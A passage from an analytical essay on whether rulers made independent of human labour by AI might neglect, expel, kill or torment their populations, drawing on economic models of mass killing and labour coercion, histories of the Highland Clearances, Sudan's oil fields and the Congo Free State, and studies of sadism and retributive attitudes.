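*The Intelligence Curse* gives reasons to expect this to be worse than the resource curse, the tendency of resource-rich countries to grow more slowly and leave more people poor. Oil runs out, so a government such as Saudi Arabia's has a reason to develop industries that employ people, whereas AI would not run out and would keep improving. Oil states also still need people as managers, officials and soldiers. Some oil rulers, including Oman's, paid for welfare because they feared revolt, but Drago and Laine expect surveillance and drones to remove that fear. They add that a ruler who has bought people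 off can go back to repression.

Kulveit and colleagues argue more broadly that states have served their people partly because they needed them. Even ordinary tax collection relies on most people paying without being forced to. They argue that the need to invest in education and the rule of law helped turn South Korea and Taiwan from autocracies into democracies after two generations. They suggest that people underrate how much this dependence matters because nobody has ever seen a society without it. That is plausible, but the lack of such a society also makes the claim hard to test. Religious charities, reform movements and ideas about rights developed in the same countries over the same centuries, so their effects are difficult to separate from those of the need for soldiers and taxpayers.

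### Voters and constitutions

One objection is that voters and constitutions may already constrain rulers when money from AI arrives. Norway was a stable democracy with honest officials when it found oil, and by 2025 its oil fund held more than $300,000 for each inhabitant. Drago and Laine cite research by Masi and Ricciuti, who found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those that were already fairly democratic did not. Wiens explains Norway and Canada similarly, arguing that politicians there need votes and that voters can take them elsewhere.

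Voters without wages might even demand more from the state than voters do now. In McGuire and Olson's model, a ruling majority takes less in tax for itself than a dictator would, because its members also earn money in the market and earn less when high taxes reduce output. A majority with no earnings to protect would want to tax AI companies as heavily as a dictator would, and could share out the proceeds.

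Drago and Laine reply that few countries are as well governed as Norway, and that the prospect of finding oil seldom leads a country to become a model democracy. A more serious difficulty is that although oil reduced Norway's need for taxpayers, the country still relies on Norwegians to run the ministries, police the streets and count the votes. These people could refuse to help a prime minister who cancelled an election. Kulveit and colleagues describe a future in which elections continue but AI systems draft and carry out most of the laws, leaving voters and even politicians with little control. Norway is good evidence that a democracy can survive unearned income, but it cannot show whether one would survive if AI replaced its officials and police.

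### Owning a share of the machines

People who lost their wages might live on dividends from AI companies. Kulveit and colleagues accept that capital ownership or a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) could leave people well off even as they lost influence over the economy.

It is less clear that a ruler would respect their shares. Olson's bandit leaves people part of their income because they would work less if he took more, but if a ruler confiscated the dividends of shareholders who do no work, the machines would produce just as much. Savers would probably stop investing in such companies, which would restrain a ruler who needed private investment, but not one who could order his machines to build more machines.

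Wiens notes that governments can tax oil wells very heavily because the wells are expensive, easy to monitor and impossible to move. Data centres are vulnerable for much the same reasons, though their owners might copy the software abroad. Shares in companies across several foreign countries would be safer, at least until the rulers of those countries also decided to tax them heavily.

A basic income avoids the problem of who owns the shares, but it makes people depend on the state. Kulveit and colleagues point out that a state which hands out the wealth from AI gains economic leverage over its citizens.

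### Motives other than incentives

These theories describe what rulers have to do, and a ruler may choose to do more. Wiens deliberately leaves goodwill out of his definition of a responsive government and counts only governments that citizens constrain. Drago and Laine accept that culture and institutions are strong forces, but think incentives usually override them in the long run. They cite the historian Ian Morris, who argues that almost all farming societies became hierarchical and patriarchal, and that industry later rewarded states for having educated workers and free markets. They also cite a model by McInnes and colleagues in which states have to adopt institutions that can compete with those of other states, even if the population suffers.

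Both arguments rely on competition. A king who spent his money on the poor instead of the army risked losing his kingdom to a neighbour who did not, so over the centuries the kings who survived tended to be those who put the army first. But a ruler whom AI had made safe from neighbours, rivals and subjects could spend as much on people as he liked without endangering his rule, so his own character would matter more than a medieval king's did. The intelligence curse therefore describes companies and competing states better than it describes a completely secure ruler, who would not need to help people but would not need to save money by neglecting them either.

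### What neglected people could do for themselves

People might manage on their own under a ruler who had lost interest in them. Olson observes that hunter-gatherers had little reason to conquer other bands or keep slaves, because captives produced too little beyond their own food to justify guarding them. People who produce nothing worth taking may be fairly safe from exploitation if they have somewhere to live.

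They would also need the ruler to stop taxing them. Azfar and McGuire consider a dictator who lets a region elect its own government, with full power to tax and spend for the good of the inhabitants. They show that this government would choose to do nothing, because the dictator's taxes are already so high that any further tax would reduce output and income by more than the extra public goods were worth. A ruler who cut services but kept collecting taxes would leave people poor and make it harder for them to replace the services.

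The worked example shows how much land and taxes matter. With *A* at 2, people whom the ruler still taxed would keep 0.5. If he left them alone and they could pay for their own public goods without discouraging work, they would do best to spend 1 and produce 2. That would leave them with 1, still only a fiftieth of what they kept before AI. But if they also had enough land and tools to keep *A* at 20, they would spend 100, produce 200 and have 100 left, twice what they kept before AI.

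A ruler who gets 1,000 from machines would lose very little by leaving them alone in either case. In the second case, though, they would hold a large amount of good land.

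## The view that people who are not needed may be killed or driven out

A ruler who doesn't need people's work may still want their land, or may dislike sharing an income with them. On the third of the five views, such a ruler could kill them or drive them out. The best-known examples concern land, but the argument also applies to money, and economists have developed that version in more detail.

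### Killing as a calculation

Esteban, Morelli and Rohner (2015), in *Strategic Mass Killings*, ask whether a ruling group could gain by exterminating another group, regardless of anyone's feelings about it. In their model, one group controls the government and the other can revolt. The country's income comes from rents on resources such as oil and from what its people produce. To prevent a revolt, the rulers can either give the other group as much as it could expect to gain by revolting or exterminate it. Extermination permanently ends that group's claims, but the rulers lose its labour. An earlier draft of the paper (2010) treats forced displacement as equivalent to killing, because both make the other group smaller.

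Killing pays if

*R* > (*d* − *βN*)(1 − *δ*) + *δβN*j

where

- *R* is the country's yearly income from resource rents,
- *β* is what each person produces in a year,
- *N*j is the number of people in the ruling group, *N*i the number in the out-group, and *N* the two together,
- *d* is the damage that a civil war would do, and
- *δ* is the weight that people put on the future. If *δ* is 0.9, the first year counts for a tenth of the total and all later years together for nine tenths.

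In an example country, the out-group has 40 people and the ruling group has 60. Each person produces 1 a year, rents bring in 40 a year, a war would destroy 50, and *δ* is 0.9. The country's total income is therefore 140 a year. If the out-group won a revolt, it would have 90 left in the first year. It would then kill or expel the old rulers in its turn and live on the rents and its own work, which come to 80 a year. Weighted by *δ*, these two incomes average 81 a year. The out-group's chance of winning equals its share of the population, 40 percent, so it can expect 32.4 a year from a revolt. The rulers must leave it at least that much to prevent one.

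The rulers keep 107.6 if they pay it. If they kill the out-group instead, they have all 140 in the first year and 100 a year afterwards, which averages 104, so peace is slightly better for them. The formula gives the same answer, because rents are 40, below the threshold of 49. But if each person produced half as much, the threshold would fall to 27 and the rulers would be better off killing the out-group.

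The 2010 draft adds that if foreign governments or a new constitution force the rulers to share rents in proportion to population, the rulers gain more by making the other group smaller. A bad government that can no longer discriminate against a minority may therefore decide to get rid of it. Esteban and colleagues think this helps explain the killings that began in Darfur, in western Sudan, in 2003, when the country's oil income was growing and peace agreements elsewhere in Sudan had raised the prospect of elections. Estimates of the deaths range from 70,000 to 400,000.

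A law that gave every inhabitant an equal share of a country's income from AI could create the same incentive. If 100 people shared an income of 1,000, each person who disappeared would leave another 10 for the rest. Giving a group a fixed share regardless of its size would remove the reason to shrink the group, but there would still be a reason to wipe it out.

### When people are useless but still dangerous

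Esteban and colleagues tie a group's chance of winning to its size. AI could break that link, since a large population might have no chance at all against automated police. The extension below, which is not in their paper, therefore lets the chance vary on its own. Let *p* be the out-group's chance of winning a revolt and *S* the country's total income, *R* + *βN*. Killing then pays if

*p* × [*S* − (1 − *δ*)*d* − *δβN*j] > *δβN*i

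The rulers gain from killing when the cost of keeping the group quiet (the left side) is greater than the output they would lose by killing (the right side). If *p* equals the out-group's share of the population, this condition is the same as the original threshold.

The table uses the same country as before.

| The out-group is | *β* | *p* | Price of peace | Output lost by killing | Better for the rulers |
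|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| useful and dangerous | 1 | 0.4 | 32.4 | 36 | Peace |
| useless but dangerous | 0 | 0.4 | 14 | 0 | Killing |
| useful but harmless | 1 | 0 | 0 | 36 | Peace |
| useless and harmless | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Neither |

People are in most danger when they are no longer needed but still pose a threat. The order in which AI takes over jobs could therefore matter a great deal. If it replaced the police and the army first, the out-group would become harmless while it was still needed (moving from the first row to the third) and only later become unneeded (the fourth row), so the rulers would never gain by killing its members. If AI replaced office and factory workers first, the out-group would become unneeded while it was still a threat (the second row), and it might not survive that stage.

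In the 2010 draft, groups fight harder when they expect the winner to massacre the loser. An out-group that expected to become useless would have most reason to revolt while its members still had jobs and could go on strike. The rulers would know this, so they might attack first, as governments seem to do after oil is discovered but before the money arrives.

Income from AI could also make killing profitable even if people remained just as productive. If *R* rises from 40 to 1,000 and *β* stays at 1, the out-group could take much more income, and killing is profitable if *p* is above about 3.5 percent. Extra income matters here because somebody else might take it, whereas by itself it did not change the ruler's choice in the earlier example about spending on public goods.

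The size of the ruling group matters too. Most governments that committed mass murder had a large population of their own to farm, work and fight. A dictator alone could not have killed everybody else, because nobody would have been left to do the work. Suppose one person rules and the other 99 form the out-group. With *β* at 1 and *p* at 0.4, he loses 53.6 under peace and would lose 89.1 by killing them, so he chooses peace. With *β* at 0, he loses nothing by killing them, however many there are. AI could therefore put a whole population in a position that only minorities or conquered peoples have been in before.

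These results depend on leaving out some things a real ruler would consider. In the model, rulers who kill lose only the victims' labour, whereas a real massacre uses up weapons and may bring sanctions, foreign armies or a mutiny. The rulers also have only two choices. If they could keep the out-group quiet with cameras and police for 2 a year, they would do that in the first row rather than pay 32.4. In the second row, they would still kill, to save the 2, unless killing had costs of its own. So cheap surveillance protects useful people from massacre much more reliably than it protects useless ones.

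In the last row, the rulers neither gain nor lose by killing, so small considerations decide whether they do it. Suppose that each of the 40 people costs the ruler 0.05 a year to feed and occupies land worth another 0.05 a year to him. Without them he would be 4 a year better off, which is a tenth of his income if he has 40 but only 0.4 percent if he has 1,000. The richer ruler would probably spare them if he had a slight distaste for killing, but he might kill them if he slightly disliked them. The model leaves out considerations like these, so it cannot determine what happens to people who are both useless and harmless.

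### The evidence on oil and mass killing

Esteban and colleagues tested their theory by comparing countries and ethnic groups. Both comparisons supported their prediction that mass killings are more likely where there are large rents from oil, gas or diamonds. Earlier studies had found that autocracies were more likely than democracies to commit mass killings. In the 2010 draft, this difference was no longer statistically significant once the analysis allowed for earlier killings and some other differences between countries.

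In the original model, a small out-group is fairly safe because it has little chance of winning and is cheap to buy off. In the version with a separate *p*, this may not hold for a small group living on oil-rich land. Suppose the out-group has 10 members out of 100. If its chance of winning is 10 percent, peace costs 5.4 and killing would cost 9, so the rulers pay for peace. But a small group that lives around the wells can sabotage them or try to secede with them. If this gives it the equivalent of a 40 percent chance of winning, peace costs 21.6 and killing costs less.

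The 2010 draft also reports that between 1960 and 2000, mass killings took place in 50 of 152 civil wars but in none of 23 wars between states. Esteban and colleagues explain that people in a conquered foreign country have no right to a share of the victor's budget, so he gains little by reducing their numbers, whereas the losers of a civil war go on living in the same state and asking for a share. There are also simpler explanations. Armies in a civil war often cannot tell fighters from villagers, and many wars between states end before either side controls much of the other's population. The period also leaves out the Second World War, in which Germany murdered millions of foreign civilians.

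The evidence on oil has much the same weaknesses as DeMeritt and Young's evidence on repression, since other features of oil states, or reverse causation, could explain the pattern. Only about 50 mass killings have occurred since 1945, so a few unusual countries could also strongly affect the estimates.

It is also unclear how much of the effect comes from people being useless. Oil gives rulers money for weapons and gives rebels something to fight over, and either could lead to more killing even where everybody's labour was badly needed. The theory predicts more killing where labour is less productive, but those countries are also poor, and many have weak governments. On this last point, the evidence may not apply to AI at all, because the 2010 draft predicts more mass killing where the state is weak, and a ruler with automated police and officials would have an unusually strong state.

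Some of the worst cases do not fit the calculation. The 2010 draft itself mentions governments that killed large numbers of people without facing any armed opposition, including those of Stalin, Mao during the Cultural Revolution, and the Khmer Rouge in Cambodia. All three relied on the labour of the population they were killing. Ideology and fear of imaginary enemies probably each explain more of these killings than a calculation about rents does.

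### People who are in the way

People can be a nuisance to a ruler because of where they live, even if they claim none of his money. Wolfe (2006), in *Settler colonialism and the elimination of the native*, describes how settlers try to dissolve the native society and build a new one on the land they have taken. Wolfe calls this a logic of elimination and argues that it has sometimes led to genocide but is not the same as genocide. Settlers can also get land by moving people to reservations, or by breaking up their communities so that nobody is left to claim it.

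The United States took land and labour largely from different people. An enslaved woman's children belonged to her owner and made him richer, so he had a financial reason to keep them alive. Georgia's settlers gained nothing from the birth of a Cherokee child, whose family lived on land the settlers wanted. Esteban and colleagues quote Thomas Jefferson's threat that any tribe the Americans had to fight would be "exterminated, or driven beyond the Mississippi". Killing the Cherokee or driving them out would have given the settlers the land. In the 1830s the US government drove them out, and thousands of them died.

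Colonists generally began by trying to persuade native people to work, according to Wolfe (2013). This usually had little success, but he lists exceptions such as Spanish mining in the Andes and the Australian cattle industry, which used Aboriginal labour. Historians of particular colonies have criticised the general theory, and many colonies took both land and labour from the same people. Still, the exceptions fit the idea that people were safer from removal where somebody wanted their work, though the Andean mines showed that they were not necessarily safer from other harms.

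The Highland Clearances are a closer example of a ruler who stops needing his own people. Until the middle of the eighteenth century, a chief in the Scottish Highlands wanted many tenants because they fought for him. After the Jacobite rising of 1745, the British government broke the chiefs' military power. Tenants were then useful mainly for the rent they paid, and sheep farmers could pay more. Between 1807 and 1821, the managers of the Sutherland estate moved thousands of people from the inland valleys to small plots on the coast and let the valleys for sheep. In 1814 one of the managers, Patrick Sellar, had houses in Strathnaver burned down. A court tried him for culpable homicide, the Scottish term for manslaughter, and acquitted him.

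The west coast and the islands offer even stronger evidence, because landlords there changed their minds about the same tenants. During the Napoleonic Wars they made large profits from kelp, an ash used in soap and glass that tenants produced by burning seaweed. The work required many people, so landlords opposed emigration and supported a law of 1803 that made the passage to America more expensive. In the 1820s cheaper imports ruined the kelp trade. Landlords then began paying for their tenants to emigrate, and evicted some who refused. In 1851 John Gordon of Cluny shipped well over a thousand people from his island estates to Canada, some of them by force.

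Highland landlords did not massacre anybody. The law would have punished them, and they had no reason to kill tenants they could send overseas. When the potato crop failed in 1846, some landlords spent heavily on food for tenants who were of little use to them, while others took the chance to clear their land of tenants. This is roughly what we would expect in the last row of the table, where the treatment of tenants depends on the landlord's character.

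The emigrants also had somewhere to go. Driving people out is an alternative to killing them only if some place will take them or cannot keep them out. Many Highlanders settled on land in Canada that other settlers had taken from its inhabitants. A ruler who controlled a whole continent, or whose neighbours had closed borders and no need for workers, would have fewer ways to get rid of people without killing them, though he could still move them to land he did not want.

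### Sudan's oil fields

Sudan's government cleared people off land for income that did not depend on their work. Human Rights Watch traces this to the years 1978 to 1998, when Chevron and then Arakis held the rights to a large area in the south. Soldiers and Baggara militia, horsemen from a neighbouring people, drove out the Dinka and Nuer herders. They looted the herders' cattle and left them without land or any other means of living.

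Displacement in Sudan got worse after 1998, when the civil war reached the main oil fields. Human Rights Watch's *Internal Displacement and International Humanitarian Law* estimates that about 204,500 people had to flee their homes in Western Upper Nile, an oil region, between mid-1998 and February 2001, around 134,000 of them in the last fourteen months. These are rough figures from relief agencies' records, and they probably leave out many people who hid in swamps or remote areas. Some people also fled fighting between southern factions that the government had helped to arm.

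The clearing of people and the drilling for oil were closely linked. Human Rights Watch reports that in one place the oil consortium put up a rig and extended its road once the people had gone. It also reports that the Swedish company Lundin stopped work in another concession for eighteen months and went back in late 2000, after the army and its militias had burned many thousands of Nuer out of their homes.

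These villagers were close to the second row of the table. The oil companies could manage without their labour, but the government regarded them as "security threats" because of their ethnic group and because it assumed they sympathised with the rebels. The rebels were a real danger to the oil, even if most of the villagers had nothing to do with them. In January 2002 Lundin suspended work again after rebels had united and attacked convoys. The case is therefore poor evidence about people who are merely in the way. If no rebels had been able to reach the wells, the government might have let the herders graze their cattle nearby, since a well takes up little room.

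The government also seems to have wanted to control the people more than to kill them. In July 1999 it banned relief flights to most of the region but allowed food into towns that its army held, so hungry people had to go there. Human Rights Watch calls this a textbook counterinsurgency. Such a policy could kill many people without anybody having decided to exterminate them.

A court may soon decide whether company executives share the blame. Swedish prosecutors have charged Ian Lundin and Alexandre Schneiter, former leaders of the company, with complicity in grave war crimes. Stockholms tingsrätt has moved the verdict from 3 December 2026 to 17 February 2027 (*Judgment in the case concerning complicity in grave war crimes in Sudan*, 2026). Johansson reports in *Advokaterna om uppskjuten dom* (2026) that the defence lawyers expect a complete acquittal.

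For a ruler with AI, the equivalent of the oil fields would be land for power stations, mines and data centres. At first he could probably build on empty desert and would have no reason to take land from farmers. The danger would grow if the machines kept expanding and good sites ran out, or if people nearby could damage the machines. A village beside the ruler's main power line might be in more danger than a city a thousand kilometres away.

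### Cruelty to people who are needed

Rulers can also be cruel to people they need, most obviously in the Congo Free State, which belonged to Leopold II personally from 1885 to 1908. In the 1890s the spread of rubber tyres made its wild rubber very valuable. Villagers had to collect it from vines scattered through the forest, where guards could not watch them, so soldiers and company agents took women hostage until the men came back with enough. They flogged people who fell short and burned villages that refused. Officers who suspected their men of wasting ammunition demanded a severed hand for each cartridge, and some soldiers cut hands off the living to make up the number. Nobody took a census, but many historians think that millions died, a large share of them from hunger and disease.

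Being needed protects a population from extermination much better than it protects individuals from murder and torture. Leopold's agents needed the villagers as a group but could do without any one of them. If killing one villager in a hundred frightened the other 99 into collecting 10 percent more rubber, the total would rise by about 9 percent.

How easily a master can replace people also affects how he treats them. Slave traders brought more than two million Africans to the British Caribbean, yet fewer than a million enslaved people were alive there when slavery ended in the 1830s. Sugar planters always needed labour, but they worked people very hard, fed them badly and bought others when they died. After Britain banned the slave trade in 1807, planters could no longer do this so easily. They now needed the people they already had, and many took more trouble to keep enslaved women's babies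 alive.

Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2011), in *The Economics of Labor Coercion*, explain why an employer may be more cruel to workers when their labour is worth more. In their model an employer offers a worker a job and chooses how much to spend on "guns", which stands for any way of making it worse to refuse. This includes armed guards, friendly judges and the confiscation of identity papers, a practice familiar to migrant workers in the Gulf. A worker who refuses the job gets

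*ū* − *g*

where *ū* is what she could get elsewhere and *g* is the harm that the employer does to her before she gets away. The larger *g* is, the less he has to pay her to stay.

If the worker takes the job, she chooses how hard to work. Her effort, *a*, is the probability that the work succeeds, and the employer pays her only if it does. Each extra unit of coercion lets him cut that payment by one, which saves him *a* on average, so he adds coercion until the last unit costs him *a*. In a simple case where *g* units cost him *g*²/2 and she has poor alternatives, he chooses *g* = *a*. He uses 0.8 units on a worker whose effort succeeds eight times in ten, 0.2 on one whose effort succeeds twice in ten, and none on someone who does no work for him.

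Anything that makes it worthwhile to get more effort out of workers, such as a rise in the price of rubber or a more productive employer, will then increase coercion. People usually gain by working for a more productive firm in an ordinary labour market, but in this model they are worse off there because the firm has more reason to coerce them. Better alternatives elsewhere reduce coercion.

This helps to explain why labour shortages have had such different results in different places. When disease killed much of the Caribbean's population, Europeans brought in slaves. After the Black Death, serfdom declined in western Europe, where lords were short of workers but serfs could find better work in the towns. In eastern Europe, forced labour increased as the population fell. Acemoglu and Wolitzky think the main effect there was to raise grain prices, which made serfs' work more valuable without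 giving them anywhere better to go.

The model covers only coercion used to make people work, so it cannot explain a guard who beats prisoners for fun. It implies that a ruler who no longer needed anybody's labour would have no reason to use cruelty to get it. That could be a great improvement for somebody in the position of a Congolese villager in 1900, provided he could keep his fields and the ruler's soldiers stayed away.

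The period before that could be harder for the people still doing the work. If AI took over most jobs while mines and building sites still needed workers, a miner would have few other ways to earn a living, and each miner's work might be worth more. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, both changes lead to more coercion. Skilled technicians would probably do better. They find that coercion is most common in simple, exhausting work and rare where the job requires care or skills specific to the employer. A technician who had been beaten could also badly damage a power station.

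The Congolese were eventually no longer needed to gather wild rubber. By the First World War, plantations in Asia were producing rubber more cheaply, and the trade that had killed so many people shrank to very little. But the Belgian colonial government, which had taken over from Leopold in 1908, still wanted labour. It forced villagers to grow cotton and helped companies recruit men, often by force, for copper mines and palm oil plantations.

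## The view that some rulers would be cruel without any need to be

A ruler whose machines did the work would have no reason to mutilate people for rubber, as Leopold's agents did. On the fourth view, he might still hurt people even if he neither needed nor feared them, because he enjoyed their pain, believed they deserved it, or held an ideology that required victims.

These motives lead to different victims. Suppose the police bring in a thief, a priest and a six-year-old girl. A ruler who enjoyed other people's pain might choose any of them. One who cared only about what people deserved would punish the thief and let the others go. One who wanted to rid the country of religion would take the priest, and one who wanted to rid it of a race might take the girl because of who her grandparents were.

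| Motive | Likely victims | When the ruler would stop |
|---|---|---|
| Enjoyment | Anyone whose pain he can see | When he gets bored, though perhaps only for a while |
| Desert | People he thinks have done wrong | At the end of the sentence, or never if he thinks it should last for ever |
| Ideology | Members of a group that the ideology condemns | When the group is gone, unless the ideology then condemns another |

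### Enjoyment of other people's pain

Psychologists define sadism as the enjoyment of other people's suffering and measure it with questionnaires that include statements such as "Hurting people is exciting". *Behavioral Confirmation of Everyday Sadism* (Buckels, Jones and Paulhus, 2013) tested whether students with high scores would do harm.

In their first experiment, 71 psychology students each chose one of four unpleasant jobs: killing live pill bugs, helping the experimenter kill them, cleaning dirty toilets, or enduring pain from ice water. The researchers had turned a coffee grinder into a bug-crunching machine and given the bugs names, but a hidden barrier kept the bugs away from the blades. Nineteen students chose to kill and 19 chose to help. A student whose sadism score was one standard deviation higher had about twice the odds of choosing to kill. This estimate controlled for gender,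 fear of bugs and three other "dark" traits: psychopathy (callousness and impulsiveness), narcissism (self-importance) and Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate people). Among students with high sadism scores, those who chose to kill bugs reported more pleasure afterwards than those who didn't.

The researchers deliberately offered no pleasant job, because they expected that most people would have taken one. So the fact that more than half the students chose to kill bugs or help kill them doesn't mean that half of all students are sadists. A ruler would have plenty of pleasant alternatives. The link with sadism was also fragile, since it was statistically significant only when the researchers held gender and fear of bugs constant.

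The second experiment came closer to the position of a ruler whom nobody can threaten. Another 71 students played a reaction game against an opponent who, unknown to them, did not exist. In each round they chose how loud a blast of noise, up to 90 decibels, to give the opponent if they won. The opponent always chose no noise, so the students had nothing to avenge. 32 of the students could deliver the blast immediately, while the other 39 first had to count letters in a page of nonsense text.

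When hurting the opponent took no effort, students with higher sadism scores gave louder blasts of noise (a correlation of 0.57). After they learned that the opponent would not hit back, they also chose louder blasts than their first choice would have predicted. The first view implies the reverse, that people become milder when they have nothing to fear.

Buckels and colleagues also concluded that only sadists would work for the chance to hurt an innocent person. The evidence for this is thin. Once they took the other dark traits into account, a link as strong as the one they found would turn up by chance about 8 times in 100, and that analysis seems to cover only 27 people. The easy version of the task is more relevant to a ruler with AI, who would only have to give an order. In that version, psychopathy predicted strong blasts about as well as sadism did, and narcissism predicted them less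 strongly. So if hurting people took no effort, a ruler might do it without being a sadist.

Economists have tried something similar with money. In *The pleasure of being nasty*, Abbink and Sadrieh (2009) gave two players some money each and let each of them destroy some of the other's. The pairs played repeatedly. Destroying money brought a player no gain, and Halliday (2010) notes that it cost nothing either. In one version, chance also destroyed some of the money, so players who lost money could not tell whether the other player had destroyed it. Players in this version destroyed money in almost 40 percent of their decisions. They rarely destroyed any when everybody could see who had done it. Improbable Research's *The pleasure of being nasty* (2016) quotes the economists' explanation that the difference was "due to fear of retaliation, not due to kindness".

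A ruler with nothing to fear would be in much the same position as the players who could hide. But losing a little money in a laboratory is much less serious than being tortured, and some players may have been bored or curious. Others may have been retaliating against a partner they suspected of destroying their money earlier.

Abbink and Herrmann dealt with this last problem in *The moral costs of nastiness* (2009) by having people play only once, so that they had nothing to retaliate for. Destroying the other player's money now also cost the destroyer something. People still destroyed significantly more when there was a chance that the money would vanish anyway, which suggests that they found it easier to be nasty when they had an excuse. Rulers can often find a similar excuse. If wages had collapsed and people were going hungry whatever the ruler did, he could tell himself that his cruelty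 made little difference.

Nobody knows how many people would enjoy real cruelty if they could get away with it. *What is malevolence?*, an essay on dark traits and the long-term future, cites survey answers from more than 37,000 people. Over 16 percent agreed that they "would like to make some people suffer", even if they had to suffer too. Some of them may have been thinking of an abusive former partner, and agreed more because they thought that person deserved to suffer than because they would enjoy it.

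It is also unclear whether a sadistic ruler would ever be satisfied. Psychologists suggested in 1999 that sadism might be addictive, but apparently nobody has studied this directly. There is some evidence that sadists care whether the victim is really suffering, so a ruler might not be content with actors or with robots that only screamed. He could not watch everyone, however. If he spent ten hours a day on it and gave each victim ten minutes, he would reach about 22,000 people a year, or fewer than 1 in 2,000 in a country of 50 million. This limit would not apply if he enjoyed merely knowing that people were suffering somewhere.

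*Sadism and s-risks from first principles* (Buhler, 2025) defines sadism more broadly, as any preference for more suffering for its own sake. This includes someone who wants a murderer to suffer but would take no pleasure in it. Buhler distinguishes sadism from spite, the wish to frustrate what other people want. A spiteful ruler could be satisfied with banning a village's favourite festival even if the ban barely upset the villagers, whereas a sadistic ruler would want them to be miserable.

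Buhler thinks it very unlikely, by default, that anyone would create suffering on an astronomical scale out of sadism, and worries that even discussing the possibility could spread the idea. Trying to keep sadists from power could also have side effects, such as leaving more groups competing over the long-term future, and fighting between them could cause a great deal of suffering.

### The belief that people deserve to suffer

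Many people believe that wrongdoers deserve to suffer whether or not it does any good, a view called retributivism. Usually they want this only for serious criminals, and only up to a point. In *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, Althaus and colleagues (2026) worry about people who accept neither limit. They surveyed 3,082 adults in six countries and analysed the answers of the 1,084 who passed their checks for attention, honesty and consistency.

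To count as "consistent and concerning", a person had to do three things:

- agree with a statement in favour of eternal punishment, such as that we should create hell if it doesn't exist,
- choose "forever" when asked separately how long the most evil people should feel unbearable pain, and
- say that at least 1 percent of humanity deserves unbearable pain for ever, which would be about 80 million people.

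The table shows how many people met all three conditions for each statement.

| Statement | US, UK and Pakistan | China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey |
|---|---|---|
| If hell doesn't exist, we should create it to punish all evil people | 11–14% | 19–25% |
| We should have a system that makes deserving people feel unbearable pain for ever | 8–11% | 19–24% |
| I would create such a system if I could | 7–11% | 16–23% |

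The Chinese sample shows that people can want a hell without being religious, since most people in China are atheists or agnostics. Believing in hell is also different from wanting to build one. Christianity and Islam both teach that judgment belongs to God, and Althaus and colleagues know of no serious theologian who has proposed that people should build a hell themselves. They fear that a fanatic might build one anyway to make scripture come true.

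Careless answers could account for some of these results. If the list of durations had ten options, someone clicking at random would meet all three conditions about 4 percent of the time. That is well below 19 to 25 percent, but it is a substantial part of the lower figures. The attention checks should have removed most random clickers, but they might have missed people who agreed with everything and always chose the most extreme answer.

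The Pakistani sample was the least reliable, as only 13 percent of respondents passed the checks. Of those who did, 51 percent agreed that we should create hell, 25 percent also chose "forever", and 10.5 percent also thought that at least 1 percent of humanity deserved it. Althaus and colleagues see this steep fall as a sign of inconsistent answers. It could equally come from people who would reserve hell for Hitler and a few others, and so put the share of humanity that deserves it at zero.

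The survey is also weak evidence about differences between countries. None of the samples was representative, and one company recruited the main American and British samples while another recruited the rest.

More importantly, agreeing with a statement is very different from torturing somebody. The neuroscientist Robert Sapolsky opens his book *Behave* with a detailed fantasy about torturing Hitler, and is adamant that he would never want to act on it. Some respondents may simply have been expressing disapproval of evil. Others may have wanted hell as a deterrent, which a ruler with nothing to fear would not need.

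Althaus and colleagues reply that AI could make acting on such a wish as quick and abstract as answering a survey, because the ruler would only have to say what he wanted and machines would do it out of his sight. This is a reasonable worry, because people find it much easier to drop a bomb than to kill the same people by hand. Still, a ruler who gave such an order in anger could cancel it the next morning, unless he had told his machines never to stop.

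The survey does support a distinction between wanting people to suffer because they seem to deserve it and wanting them to suffer because one enjoys it. People who wanted to create hell scored somewhat higher on sadism, but the correlation was only 0.25. Many of them were evidently not sadists in the usual sense, so they would not necessarily lose interest as a bored sadist might.

### Ideologies that call for victims

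In *The Origins of Totalitarianism* (1951), the philosopher Hannah Arendt argued that the Nazi and Soviet camps served no useful purpose. Terror reached its height after the regimes had crushed their opponents. The prisoners' work was worth little, and during the war the Germans used scarce trains to carry Jews to their deaths. In Arendt's view, the camps existed to prove that total power over human beings was possible. The regimes first took away the prisoners' legal rights, then made it impossible for them to act morally, and finally destroyed their individuality. By then the prisoners were "superfluous", meaning that it no longer mattered to anyone who they were or whether they lived.

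Arendt feared that other governments would be tempted to use the same methods wherever economic change or population growth had left masses of people with no place in society. If she was right, a ruler who had no use for people might be more dangerous than one who did.

Arendt probably overstated how useless the camps were. In 1933 the Nazis used them to lock up communists and social democrats who really opposed the regime, and prisoners later worked in arms factories. Soviet prisoners mined gold and felled timber. Althaus and colleagues accept that deterrence, control and extracting information were important in such places, but argue that the suffering often went beyond what these purposes required.

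A more fundamental reply is that the killers believed they were defending themselves. In *Ideology and Mass Killing*, Leader Maynard (2022) argues that ideologies lead to massacres mainly by radicalising ordinary ideas about security, so that a whole group looks like a deadly danger. Nazi leaders' speeches fit this well. In October 1943 Heinrich Himmler told party officials that he had not felt entitled to kill Jewish men while letting their children grow up to take revenge.

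If Himmler meant what he said, the Holocaust fits the view that rulers are cruel because they feel threatened, but it makes that view much less comforting. Jews made up less than 1 percent of Germany's population in 1933 and had no army. The danger existed only in Nazi theory, so no weapon could have removed it. Good surveillance might reassure a merely suspicious ruler, but one who believed, as a matter of ideology, that a people was plotting by nature could take the lack of evidence as proof that they hid the plot well.

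A ruler who imagines that people threaten him has a reason to get rid of them, but not to keep them alive in pain. At Treblinka, the guards killed most of their victims within hours of arrival. Everlasting torment would make more sense to somebody who thought his enemies deserved it. The belief that people are wicked may therefore lead to worse suffering than the belief that they are only dangerous, although many ideologies include both.

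A ruler who had killed everyone in a hated group might then turn on another. Arendt observed that totalitarian governments kept finding new categories of enemy. The Soviet authorities went after richer peasants, then citizens of Polish descent, and later the Volga Germans and Crimean Tatars. The Nazis also planned to go after the Poles and even some sick Germans.

Such campaigns have often ended when the ruler died or was defeated. Stalin died in March 1953, and within weeks his successors announced an amnesty that freed more than a million prisoners. The Khmer Rouge lost power when Vietnam invaded Cambodia. A ruler who was safe from invasion, and whose machines would go on carrying out his orders after his death, could keep his campaign from ending in either way.

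Althaus and colleagues expect most sadists to be selfish and opportunistic, so a rival power might be able to make a deal with a sadist, as it might with a ruler who only wants conquest. They think fanatics would be harder to bargain with and might want to punish as many people as possible.

### The worst atrocities since 1800

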